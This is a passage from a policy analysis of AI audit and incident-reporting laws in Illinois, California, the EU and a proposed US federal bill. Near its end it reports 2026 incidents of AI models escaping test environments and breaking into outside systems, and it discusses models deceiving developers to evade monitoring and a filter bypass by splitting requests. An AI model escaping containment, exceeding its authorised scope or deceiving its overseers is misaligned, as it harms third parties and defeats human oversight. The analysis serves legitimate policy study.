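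PIP had chosen and paid TÜV, but the case doesn't show that TÜV wanted to please it. TÜV says PIP deceived it, and PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. The scope of the checks was as much to blame as the fee, because TÜV looked mainly at documents and procedures. An honest inspector who never tested an implant could still miss the fraud. Assigning PIP an auditor at random would not have fixed this, but an unannounced visit to the warehouse might have.

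The courts took years to decide what TÜV owed the women. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but must act on evidence that a product may not meet the requirements. In 2021, an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent. EU law now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years.

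An AI company could deceive its auditor much as PIP did, by showing the auditor one model and selling customers another. Illinois doesn't require surprise checks, and neither would the FRONTIER Act. It is still technically difficult to check that the model on Aldous's servers is the one the auditor tested, but the auditor could at least ask for a random week's logs without notice.

### Bans on financial interests

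The Illinois act has the same bans on financial interests and results-based pay as the FRONTIER Act, so Aldous couldn't give its auditor shares or promise a bonus for a clean report.

These rules are sensible, but they don't change the $6 million in the first row of the table. Aldous could still replace an honest auditor with a friendlier one the following year without explaining why. US securities rules require a listed company to announce a change of auditor within days and to disclose any recent disagreement with the old one. Adding a similar duty to both AI measures would cost almost nothing. It would make dismissing an honest auditor embarrassing for Aldous, though still possible.

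Neither text defines "financial interest". The phrase clearly covers shares, but it may not cover a large consulting contract, which in the model triples the cost of an honest report. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers free services. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that Senator Jerry McNerney's office put on its website, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack by an OpenAI system on Hugging Face. The investigators used the credits to run a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The credits were hardly a bribe, since METR used them up during the investigation, and without them it would have had to find the money elsewhere or do less. But an assessor that relies on such donations can investigate only as much as the developer is willing to fund.

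Illinois does not license auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must describe its conflicts of interest in its report. Aldous is the first to judge whether a firm is competent, and it has little reason to apply a strict standard.

### Licences for IVOs

The FRONTIER Act would be much stricter with IVOs. An applicant would have to show its independence from the AI industry, disclose its funding sources and check its own leaders and staff for conflicts of interest. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary on whether to grant or revoke a licence.

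The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that

- submitted a misleading plan,
- departed from its plan so far that it couldn't do its job,
- lost its independence from the industry,
- used methods that new technology had made obsolete,
- failed in its other duties under the bill, or
- verified a model that fell short of acceptable risk mitigation.

An IVO could escape the last of these only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report serious flaws, because it could lose its whole business by missing one but not by reporting one. In the model, if a licence is worth enough to the firm, honesty is the better choice even when dishonesty is fairly unlikely to be exposed.

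However, the threat of revocation works only if the Under Secretary can tell that a model has fallen short, which would be as hard for the government as it is for the IVO. Aldous would still choose and pay its IVO. Revocation is also nearly the only penalty for an IVO. The bill would make it unlawful for an IVO to knowingly misrepresent something important in a report, but section 5 sets fines only for developers. Other federal laws against lying to the government might apply.

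### Immunity from lawsuits

A licensed IVO would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Suppose an IVO carelessly passes Aldous's model, which then carries out a cyberattack that destroys $3 billion of property. The owners couldn't sue the IVO, because the immunity has an exception only for death or serious physical injury. If the attack killed 60 people, their families could sue, but they would need clear and convincing evidence of "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that term from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The families would also have to prepare their case without the IVO's files, because the court couldn't order the IVO to hand over documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request.

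NTIA's *Independent evaluations* compares AI auditing with financial auditing, where an auditor can be liable for false assurance. The argument for protecting IVOs from this liability is that a catastrophe could cause damage in the trillions, and no insurer would cover a small nonprofit for that much. Without protection, the most careful assessors might stay out of the market, leaving it to firms with little to lose. Those that stayed might fill their reports with so many warnings that the reports would be unusable.

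Immunity also removes less deterrence than it seems to, because no one can sue over a catastrophe unless it happens. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5%, damages of $100 million add only $500,000 to the expected cost of a false report, while an honest report costs $6 million. Repeat checks would do far more to keep an IVO honest than the threat of a lawsuit over a catastrophe. But a trial can also reveal what an assessor knew, and near-total immunity would make that unlikely.

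A cap on damages would be a better compromise. If an IVO's liability for negligence were capped at ten times its fee, a $5 million assessment would expose it to at most $50 million, which an insurer could plausibly cover. The insurer would then have a reason to ask how carefully the IVO works. Germany has long capped company auditors' liability for ordinary negligence.

The federal bill would give a licence and the immunity to only one of its two kinds of auditor. Compliance auditors would have neither, so they could face ordinary lawsuits.

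### California's register and Virginia's study

California's ban on unregistered AI auditors starts on 1 January 2029, according to the law's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The ban covers audits of the AI controls that companies need to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must supply its name, certifications, procedures and a short description of its services, but it doesn't have to pass an examination. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

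The rules on independence are broader than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that could reasonably impair its judgement, which would probably cover a large consulting contract. It also may not audit its own work or assign someone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months.

The legislature weakened the rule on auditors going to work for their clients. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids seeking or accepting a job only while the audit is under way, so an auditor can sign a clean report and apply to the client days later. This gap matters because developers can pay far more than nonprofits.

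Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the law's independence rules, and complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. This avoids duplicate rules, but the board knows much more about financial accounting than about testing AI models. For other auditors, the state agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, and can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. The agency has no duty to inspect a sample of audits. New York City also relied mainly on complaints to enforce its hiring law, and the city missed most of the problems in the audits it read.

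SB 813, the companion law, gives the state until January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating IVOs, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Designation is voluntary. A company may pay the IVO that assesses it "at reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result. The state can suspend an IVO for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

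According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. It would also have made a clean report much more valuable to Aldous, and a lenient assessor more attractive. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This seems the better rule while nobody knows how reliable the assessors are.

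The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gave the state's commission until 1 November 2026 to report on its IVO study. A budget amendment, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), provided $25,000 for the work.

| Measure | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Condition of entry | How an auditor can lose its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Developer | Developer | Demonstrated competence | No licence to lose |
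| FRONTIER Act (bill), compliance audit | Developer | Developer | Demonstrated competence | No licence to lose |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), adequacy assessment | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer (the bill doesn't name another payer) | Federal licence | Revocation on six grounds |
| California AB 1405 | Client | Client | Registration | Removal after a complaint |
| California SB 813 | Client, if it wants an IVO | Client | State designation, voluntary | Suspension or termination |

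### Pooling the money and assigning the auditors

None of these measures takes the choice of auditor away from the company. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose instead that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each job. The clearinghouse would be close to the Gujarat system. The government would also oversee the audit firms directly, with oversight resembling the PCAOB's.

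Garcia and Siegel Singh would let companies opt in to the fees, which is a weakness. In Gujarat, the plants under the new system could not choose their auditors, though the plants with the most to hide would presumably have wanted to. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse and hire its own auditor. Congress could fix this by accepting only the clearinghouse's audits as proof of compliance.

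A compulsory levy would be simpler. Suppose every large developer paid 0.1% of its yearly AI spending into a pool. Aldous, which spends about $13 billion a year, would pay $13 million. Lowmoor, the invented research lab, would pay about $830,000. Aldous's share would cover its own $5 million audit and leave $8 million for repeat checks and for audits of smaller labs. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

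Who controls the pool matters more than the size of the levy. If the developers ran the pool together, an auditor would have to please all of them instead of one. A government body would avoid that problem but could face political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues for relying on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so an administration that wanted to favor or punish a developer could try to influence which auditor that developer got. Assigning auditors by public lottery would make that harder.

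Developers can fairly object that an assigned auditor might lack the right skills or have weak security. The clearinghouse could match auditors to the type of risk and let a developer reject one candidate without giving a reason. Unlimited rejections would give the choice back to the developer.

In a 2024 report, NTIA recommended that the federal government build the capacity to evaluate AI systems itself, as a backstop in case private auditors didn't provide adequate assurance. Government evaluators would not depend on Aldous for their next contract, though some might hope to work there later.

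### Whether licensing would leave too few auditors

Economists often criticize occupational licensing for keeping out competitors and raising prices without clearly improving the service. This criticism could apply especially to AI auditing because the field is new. Anthropic told NTIA that the people skilled at attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses worked mainly inside the AI companies. A strict test of independence from the industry could exclude many of them, especially those who still own shares in a former employer. BSA, a software trade group, raised a related objection to the California laws, complaining that standards are still developing nationally and internationally and that a separate state regime would add to the fragmentation (MLex, 2026).

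Registration fees could also keep small auditors out. State officials estimated that the California register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, and the law lets the state charge auditors fees up to the reasonable cost of running the register. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a three-person company that audits hiring tools might have to close.

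The main reply is that the usual case against licensing assumes customers want good service. Someone who hires an unlicensed plumber wants the pipes not to leak and will complain if they do. Aldous may be happy with an audit that finds nothing, and the people it puts at risk never see the audit. Competition can then make auditors more lenient. New York City did not require auditors to be licensed, and some auditors there tested hiring tools with random numbers.

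This reply is convincing in the case of frontier developers, because there are few of them and a small number of good IVOs could do the work. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the result. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry. For hiring tools, which thousands of employers use, a cheap register combined with random inspections seems a better fit than a strict licence.

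But if the government licenses only one or two IVOs, it may be afraid to punish them. After Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms were left to audit most big listed companies. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted to helping clients evade taxes on a large scale. Federal prosecutors settled with the firm for $456 million instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another auditor. The FRONTIER Act doesn't say what a very large developer should do if its IVO loses its licence and no other IVO can take on the work. The Under Secretary would have to choose between keeping a bad assessor and having none, which is a good reason to license several before the duty begins.

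## What happens after the audit report

An assessor can report that a model is dangerous, but whether the model is made safer depends on what the law requires the company to do next and on the consequences it would face for ignoring the report.

Suppose an IVO finds that attackers would succeed half the time in getting past the safeguards of Aldous, the invented chatbot company, and judges the risk unacceptable. The IVO recommends adding a second filter on questions about biology and limiting who can use the model until the filter works. The limits would cost Aldous $2 million a day in lost sales.

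### An adverse finding, day by day

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a fairly tight timetable for adequacy assessments.

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The IVO sends its report to Aldous and to the Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time |
| Day 14 | Aldous tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations |
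| Day 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate |
| Day 30 | Aldous files a post-assessment report, including the IVO's opinion, with the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment |

Because the report goes to both at once, Aldous can't withhold bad findings or negotiate the wording after delivery. The bill doesn't stop the IVO from showing Aldous a draft, though. In a compliance audit, only the developer would receive the report, and it would have 30 days to publish it.

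Two weeks is enough time to plan a new filter but probably not to build and test one, so the IVO will often be judging a plan. The bill sets no date for finishing the work. Aldous could keep selling the model in the meantime, unless the risk was so imminent that the government issued an emergency order.

Between regular reports, an IVO would also have to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, that its recommended fixes would no longer be enough, or that something Aldous had told the government was no longer accurate. If Aldous installed the filter and the IVO concluded on day 90 that attackers had found a reliable way around it, the supplemental report would be due by day 97, Aldous's response by day 104 and the IVO's opinion by day 111. Aldous would have to send its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary by day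 118.

The public would see much less of this than the government would. Aldous would have to publish only the regular assessment, so its reply, the IVO's opinion of that reply and any supplemental report could all stay private. A customer could read in April that Aldous's safeguards were acceptable and not learn until the autumn that the IVO had withdrawn that finding in May.

### Whether anyone has to fix the problem

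Suppose Aldous answers on day 14 that it intends to do nothing. The IVO writes that this is inadequate, and Aldous files and publishes everything on time. Read literally, section 5 would not allow a fine.

Under the section, a developer can be fined for failing to retain an IVO, give it access, respond and report on time, obtain an extra assessment that the Under Secretary orders, or publish the results. It can also be fined for material misstatements or omissions in a post-assessment report. The section's list of violations does not include failing to carry out a recommended correction. The section mentions "corrective action obligations" in passing, so a government lawyer could argue that Congress meant corrections to be compulsory, but no clause creates such an obligation.

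Regulations might fill the gap, because the Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." However, that phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing and supervising IVOs, so it may only cover IVOs' correction of their own faults.

A more promising route is the duty in section 4 for developers to comply with their own frontier AI frameworks. Aldous could be fined if it wrote the new filter into its framework and then didn't install it, so it has a reason to leave the filter out. But the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks, and could try to require each one to include a commitment to make an IVO's corrections or adopt an equally effective alternative. Developers might challenge such a rule in court as going beyond what Congress authorized.

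Aldous would still face some pressure without a fine. The Under Secretary could order repeated assessments to check on the correction, and each would take money and staff time. The bill gives immunity to IVOs but not to developers. If the model later helped someone cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers would have a report showing that Aldous knew about the weakness and refused to fix it. That is a serious threat to a company that expects to be involved in a disaster, but most companies don't expect that.

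Aldous could also promise the filter on day 14, receive a favorable opinion and never install it. If it was lying when it made the promise, it could be fined for a misstatement. If it meant the promise but changed its mind a month later, the IVO would have to report that the promise no longer held, but Aldous apparently couldn't be fined for breaking it.

One reason to leave the recommendations non-binding is that an IVO is a private contractor, and its estimate of the risk may be wrong. Another is that letting an IVO order changes to a product would invite a constitutional challenge, because US courts are wary of laws that give government power to private bodies. Congress could avoid both problems by letting the Under Secretary make a recommendation binding after hearing from the developer, with a fine for ignoring it.

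### What the fines would amount to

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new violation. The bill does not cap the total. The table compares these fines with the revenue of Aldous, which took in $8 billion last year, and of the smallest company that could count as "very large," which would have taken in just over $5 billion over three years, or about $1.7 billion a year.

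| What the developer does | Maximum fine per day | Maximum fine over a year | Share of Aldous's yearly revenue | Share of the smallest company's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to publish the assessment | $1 million | $365 million | 4.6% | 22% |
| Fails to answer the IVO, file with the government or publish | $3 million | $1.1 billion | 14% | 66% |
| Does all three on time but refuses the correction | Nothing | Nothing | 0% | 0% |

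These sums are large enough to make almost any company send in its paperwork. But Aldous would save $2 million a day in sales by refusing the correction, and section 5 sets no fine for refusing.

A bad compliance audit could cost a lab more, because breaking a published framework is itself a violation of section 4. Lowmoor, the invented research lab, promised a four-week laboratory trial but stopped it after three. It could be fined up to $1 million if a court counted this as one day's violation. If the court decided that the violation lasted as long as the model was in use without a finished trial, a year's fines could reach $365 million, about nine times Lowmoor's yearly revenue. It seems odd that Lowmoor could owe so much for breaking an unusually careful promise when Aldous would owe nothing for refusing to fix safeguards that fail half the time.

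The US Attorney General could sue for these fines, and so could the attorney general of any state that opted in. Those states could therefore try to enforce the act even if the federal government had no interest in doing so. But a federal suit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. The state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might end the state's case too.

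### The consequences in Illinois

Illinois also makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. Under the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, the fine depends on severity and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act doesn't treat each day of a violation as a separate violation. Aldous takes in $1 million about every 66 minutes, and a $3 million fine would cost it less than keeping the limits on its model for two days.

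Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these fines, and the act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to respond to them. Until the next yearly audit, nobody has to check whether the developer acted on them, and the next auditor's job is to check compliance with the act, not with the earlier recommendations.

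### Two rounds of audits in Europe

Audits under the Illinois act don't begin until 2028, so the best evidence on what companies do with audit reports comes from Europe. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, X and Google Search. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) traces the demand for such checks to doubts that the data platforms publish about themselves is reliable and complete.

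Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, usually a large accounting or consulting firm. The auditor checks whether the company meets specific duties, such as letting users report illegal content, and whether it has assessed and reduced "systemic risks," for example to elections or children. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

The table combines company counts from Gjorgjiev (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, with shares of opinions from KPMG's *DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026).

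| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines covered | 19 | 23 |
| Those with at least one negative finding | 18 | 19 |
| Opinions that were positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions that were positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions that were negative | 11% | 6% |

Wikipedia was the only audited company without a negative finding in the first round. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their reports when most others did in late 2025, so the second-round count may be slightly low. Nearly every company can have a negative finding even though only 6% of opinions are negative, because each audit covers many duties. At that rate, an audit with 60 opinions would contain three or four negative ones.

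KPMG, itself an audit firm, calls the change between the rounds a "steady improvement." Two rounds are weak evidence of a trend, though. The figures could reflect real progress, but they could also mean that companies learned to document their work better without changing what users experience, or that auditors became more lenient.

The percentages also seem to leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion, since each column adds up to 100%. KPMG notes that European Commission investigations constrained the overall conclusions. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from the academic research project DSA Observatory, calls some of the gaps illegitimate. If auditors give no opinion on a duty because the regulator is already investigating it, readers learn least about the duties of most concern to the regulator. The FRONTIER Act would at least let the Under Secretary order a new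 assessment after a serious incident.

The same review found auditors reluctant to interpret the law or to meaningfully assess systemic risks, especially those from recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. This is a bad sign for adequacy assessments, which would require the same kind of judgement about a harder subject. Licensing and immunity might make an IVO more willing than a platform auditor to make such judgements, but it would still have an incentive to please its client.

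DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that the audits of eight platforms documented compliance in very different ways, even for a simple duty like letting influencers label paid content. Readers would have had trouble telling from the audits which platform met this duty best.

### How the platforms and the Commission responded

The DSA puts more pressure on a company to respond to its auditor than the FRONTIER Act would. Within a month of receiving recommendations, a platform must adopt a report on how it is carrying them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe what it is doing instead. A platform that violates the DSA can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Aldous would be $480 million.

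But the process is slow. According to Google's implementation report, the accounting firm EY finished its second audits of the company's services, which covered the year to 31 May, on 27 August 2025. Companies then have three months to publish. The public therefore had to wait until about November to read about practices that might have been almost 18 months old, and many AI models would have been replaced by then.

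X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers and willing to make negative findings on matters the Commission was investigating. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X hired BDO instead of working toward FTI's recommendations. The timing doesn't prove that X dropped FTI for its criticism, since companies also change auditors over price or service. But other auditors will have noticed that X replaced a firm known for being critical.

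The article also questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had announced preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, months before the platforms published their first audits, so those audits can't have started the case. They may have helped the Commission later, or in other investigations that it hasn't discussed publicly. Still, the X case gives little reason to think that a bad audit by itself leads to a fine.

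### What a redacted report leaves out

Suppose the IVO writes that its testers got past Aldous's filter in 26 of 50 attempts by splitting a dangerous request across several chats. Aldous has a good reason to remove the method, because publishing it would help attackers, but a much weaker reason to remove the success rate. It might still black out the whole sentence on the grounds that it reveals a detail of its safeguards. Its public summary could then say that the assessor had found "opportunities to strengthen" the filter.

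Under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, the public version could omit information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, safeguards, public safety, national security or privacy. It would have to describe what kind of material was omitted and why. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or an opted-in state attorney general could dispute a redaction, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether it was justified.

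The IVO couldn't start that process, although it would know best whether a redaction changed the meaning of its report. Journalists and outside researchers couldn't start it either, and the government's copy would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. One remedy would be to let the IVO add a signed sentence saying whether the public version gives a fair picture of its findings. METR already has a similar right at Anthropic.

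Congress should also deal with misleading summaries. Section 5's fine for misstatements covers what Aldous files with the government, but not the summary it publishes. Illinois, by contrast, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

The regimes also differ in how much the government itself can read.

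| Regime | Who in government gets the full report | Special procedure for disputing a redaction |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill), adequacy assessment | The Under Secretary, and the Attorney General on request | Yes, for federal officials and opted-in states |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), compliance audit | Probably the Under Secretary, though two clauses conflict | No |
| Illinois act | Nobody, as a matter of routine | No |
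| EU Digital Services Act | The Commission and the national regulator | No |

The Illinois rule is the hardest to defend. A company may have good reasons to keep a weakness from the public, but few of them apply to the officials who enforce the law. The Attorney General could argue that a heavily redacted report doesn't comply with the act, but would first have to suspect that something important was missing, and then probably go to court to see it.

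### Whether publication discourages honesty

Companies often object that people will say less to an auditor if the findings become public. An engineer might admit to an IVO that her team skipped a test, but not if she expected to read about it in the news. Company lawyers might sit in on every interview. The auditor might also soften a criticism to spare its client embarrassment, or raise it by phone and leave it out of the report.

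The DSA audits are some evidence against the strongest version of this objection, because auditors made negative findings about 18 of 19 companies even though they knew the reports would be published. But the published reports can't show what employees didn't tell the auditors. Publicity may also have contributed to the auditors' caution about systemic risks. In New York, some employers paid for bias audits and then declined to post them.

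US regulation of financial auditors offers a compromise. When a PCAOB inspection finds fault with an audit firm's quality controls, the PCAOB keeps those criticisms private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. This gives the firm a reason to be open with inspectors and a stronger reason to act on what they find.

Twelve months would be far too long for an AI model, but 60 days might work. Aldous would publish the overall verdict and the number of serious weaknesses at once. If the IVO confirmed within 60 days that the new filter worked, the details could stay private. If not, the public would learn what the IVO had recommended and that Aldous hadn't done it, but not how to get past the filter. For up to 60 days, the public would know that Aldous's model had a serious weakness but not which one. Security researchers accept a similar delay when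 they give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

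## Safety duties owed to the public, and the reporting of incidents

A yearly audit covers past work, often on models that the company has already replaced. Between audits, the public depends on the company to carry out its own duties, such as publishing what it knows about a new model and telling the authorities when something goes wrong.

### What frontier developers must do between audits

Illinois imposes substantially the same core duties as California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would create similar duties nationally.

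| Duty | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report on each new model by the day of its release | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarize risk assessments | All frontier developers |
| Summarize risks from internal use for the government | Large developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large developers, every three months unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule |
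| Make no false safety statements | All frontier developers, wherever they make the statement | All frontier developers, but only in the report on a new model |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | No provision |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers, within 72 hours | All frontier developers, within 72 hours |
| Report incidents that put life in imminent danger | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Within 24 hours, to the police or another law enforcement agency |

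Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many duties under the act begin in 2028, a year after it takes effect. The text from the Illinois General Assembly sets the 2028 date only for frameworks and audits, so incident reports and model reports seem to be due from 2027. If so, for that first year a large developer will have to summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois won't yet require it to have a framework.

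Both measures let a developer publish its report when it releases the model. Customers can read it before relying on the model, but nobody outside the company gets time to object to the release. The federal bill would also let a developer postpone publication when it supplies a model in confidence for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary for AI Security gets the report on time.

Outsiders can check compliance with a duty to publish more easily than with most other duties, because they can see when a document is missing. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. The group could make this accusation only because OpenAI had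 published the commitment, whether or not the alleged omission broke California's law. It would have been far harder for the group to show that a published assessment was wrong.

The summaries of internal risk are harder to check because the public never sees them. Illinois asks for a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment might argue that it had nothing to send. The auditor could object, because the developer's framework must describe how it assesses those risks, but the objection might come a year later.

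Illinois also fines only large frontier developers, although several of its duties apply to every frontier developer. Lowmoor, the invented research lab with $40 million in yearly revenue, would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours but would face no fine under the act for failing to do so. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, it could owe up to $1 million a day. A large developer that hid an incident for 100 days would owe at most $1 million in Illinois for a first violation, and up to $100 million under the bill.

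### Employees who raise concerns

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company failed to report something. Illinois bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger or a violation of the act to the state, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over the matter. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and share each report with officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report.

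A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds the company's billing system and sees a colleague deleting test logs probably isn't covered. California's law drew criticism over the same issue. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Illinois's law is somewhat better because it expressly preserves the state's general whistleblower law for employees who are not covered.

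The act does not protect a covered employee who reports to the auditor. An engineer who tells the auditor that her team skipped a test would have to look to other laws for protection, although auditors depend on such candor. The act also sets no fine for retaliation and gives the employee no right to sue, so she would again have to rely on the general law.

The act also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but it cites section 30, which has nothing to do with employees, instead of section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules. Read literally, the exemption doesn't protect employees' reports, and a company might be able to request a letter that one of its own engineers had sent to the state. The legislature could fix this by changing the section number.

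The federal bill has no whistleblower section. Its ban on new state obligations doesn't mention retaliation, so the Illinois protections would probably survive, but the bill would give no protection to an engineer in a state without such a law.

### Applying the definitions to the 2026 test incidents

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found four cases from the same year in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and its own review found no attempt at concealment. No injuries came to light in any of these cases.

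Neither the Illinois reporting duty nor the federal bill was in force, but whether their definitions would cover these cases depends on a few words.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Do the test cases qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Only if it results in death or injury | Always | Apparently not |
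| A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Always | Illinois: no. FRONTIER Act: OpenAI's very probably, Anthropic's arguably |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit the deception | Same conditions | Anthropic's: probably not. OpenAI's: depends on whether its models deceived the company |

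Under the Illinois definition, Anthropic would have had nothing to report, and OpenAI would have had to report only if its models had deceived it. California already has a law in force, SB 53, but state officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Like the Illinois act, SB 53 requires a death or an injury before a loss of control must be reported.

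Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in Pho's paper that Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of very serious harm. It might have covered the OpenAI case, though the company could have disputed whether the increase in risk was demonstrable. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

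The injury requirement is a poor fit for a law meant to prevent catastrophes, though it makes sense for one meant to record harm. It excludes the most useful warning, an incident in which a model escaped but happened to hurt nobody.

### What "loss of control" means

The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem but doesn't define "loss of control." If a developer loses control only when it can no longer stop the model, neither company would have had to report, assuming each could shut its model down as soon as it noticed. If a developer loses control when a model acts outside the limits the developer set, OpenAI's case clearly qualifies.

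Anthropic's cases are harder. The company could argue that Claude followed instructions to attack the targets in an exercise, and that the mistake was in how the company set up the exercise. But Anthropic never meant Claude to attack strangers, and in one case it did not find out for about seven months that Claude had done so. It is difficult to say that a developer controls a model when it doesn't know which computers the model is breaking into.

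Wording elsewhere in the bill supports the broader reading. Section 9, on state laws, refers to loss of control over "a deployed model," while the definition of a critical safety incident is not limited to deployed models. The reporting form must also state whether the incident involved internal use. Congress would presumably not require this if it wanted reports only about released models. Still, a company lawyer with 72 hours to decide might well choose the narrow reading, so a definition would help.

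A definition can also be too broad. A duty to report anything suspicious would have overwhelmed the agency with the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's search picked out. In their November report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues say that how incident information is triaged is one of the early choices that will shape the law for years, and they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One workable test would be whether a model took an unauthorized action on someone else's system. This would cover all the known break-ins without requiring anyone to decide what control means.

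Without such a test, companies decide what to disclose. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes a disclosure OpenAI made as the debate over AI safety grew more heated. Voluntary disclosures like this are welcome, but the company chooses the category, and outsiders can't tell how many cases it left out.

### Incidents that nobody looks for

The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If Claude's January break-in had been reportable, Anthropic could have reported it in August and met the deadline. This rule is fair to a company that was honestly unaware, but it means a developer with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report than a careful one.

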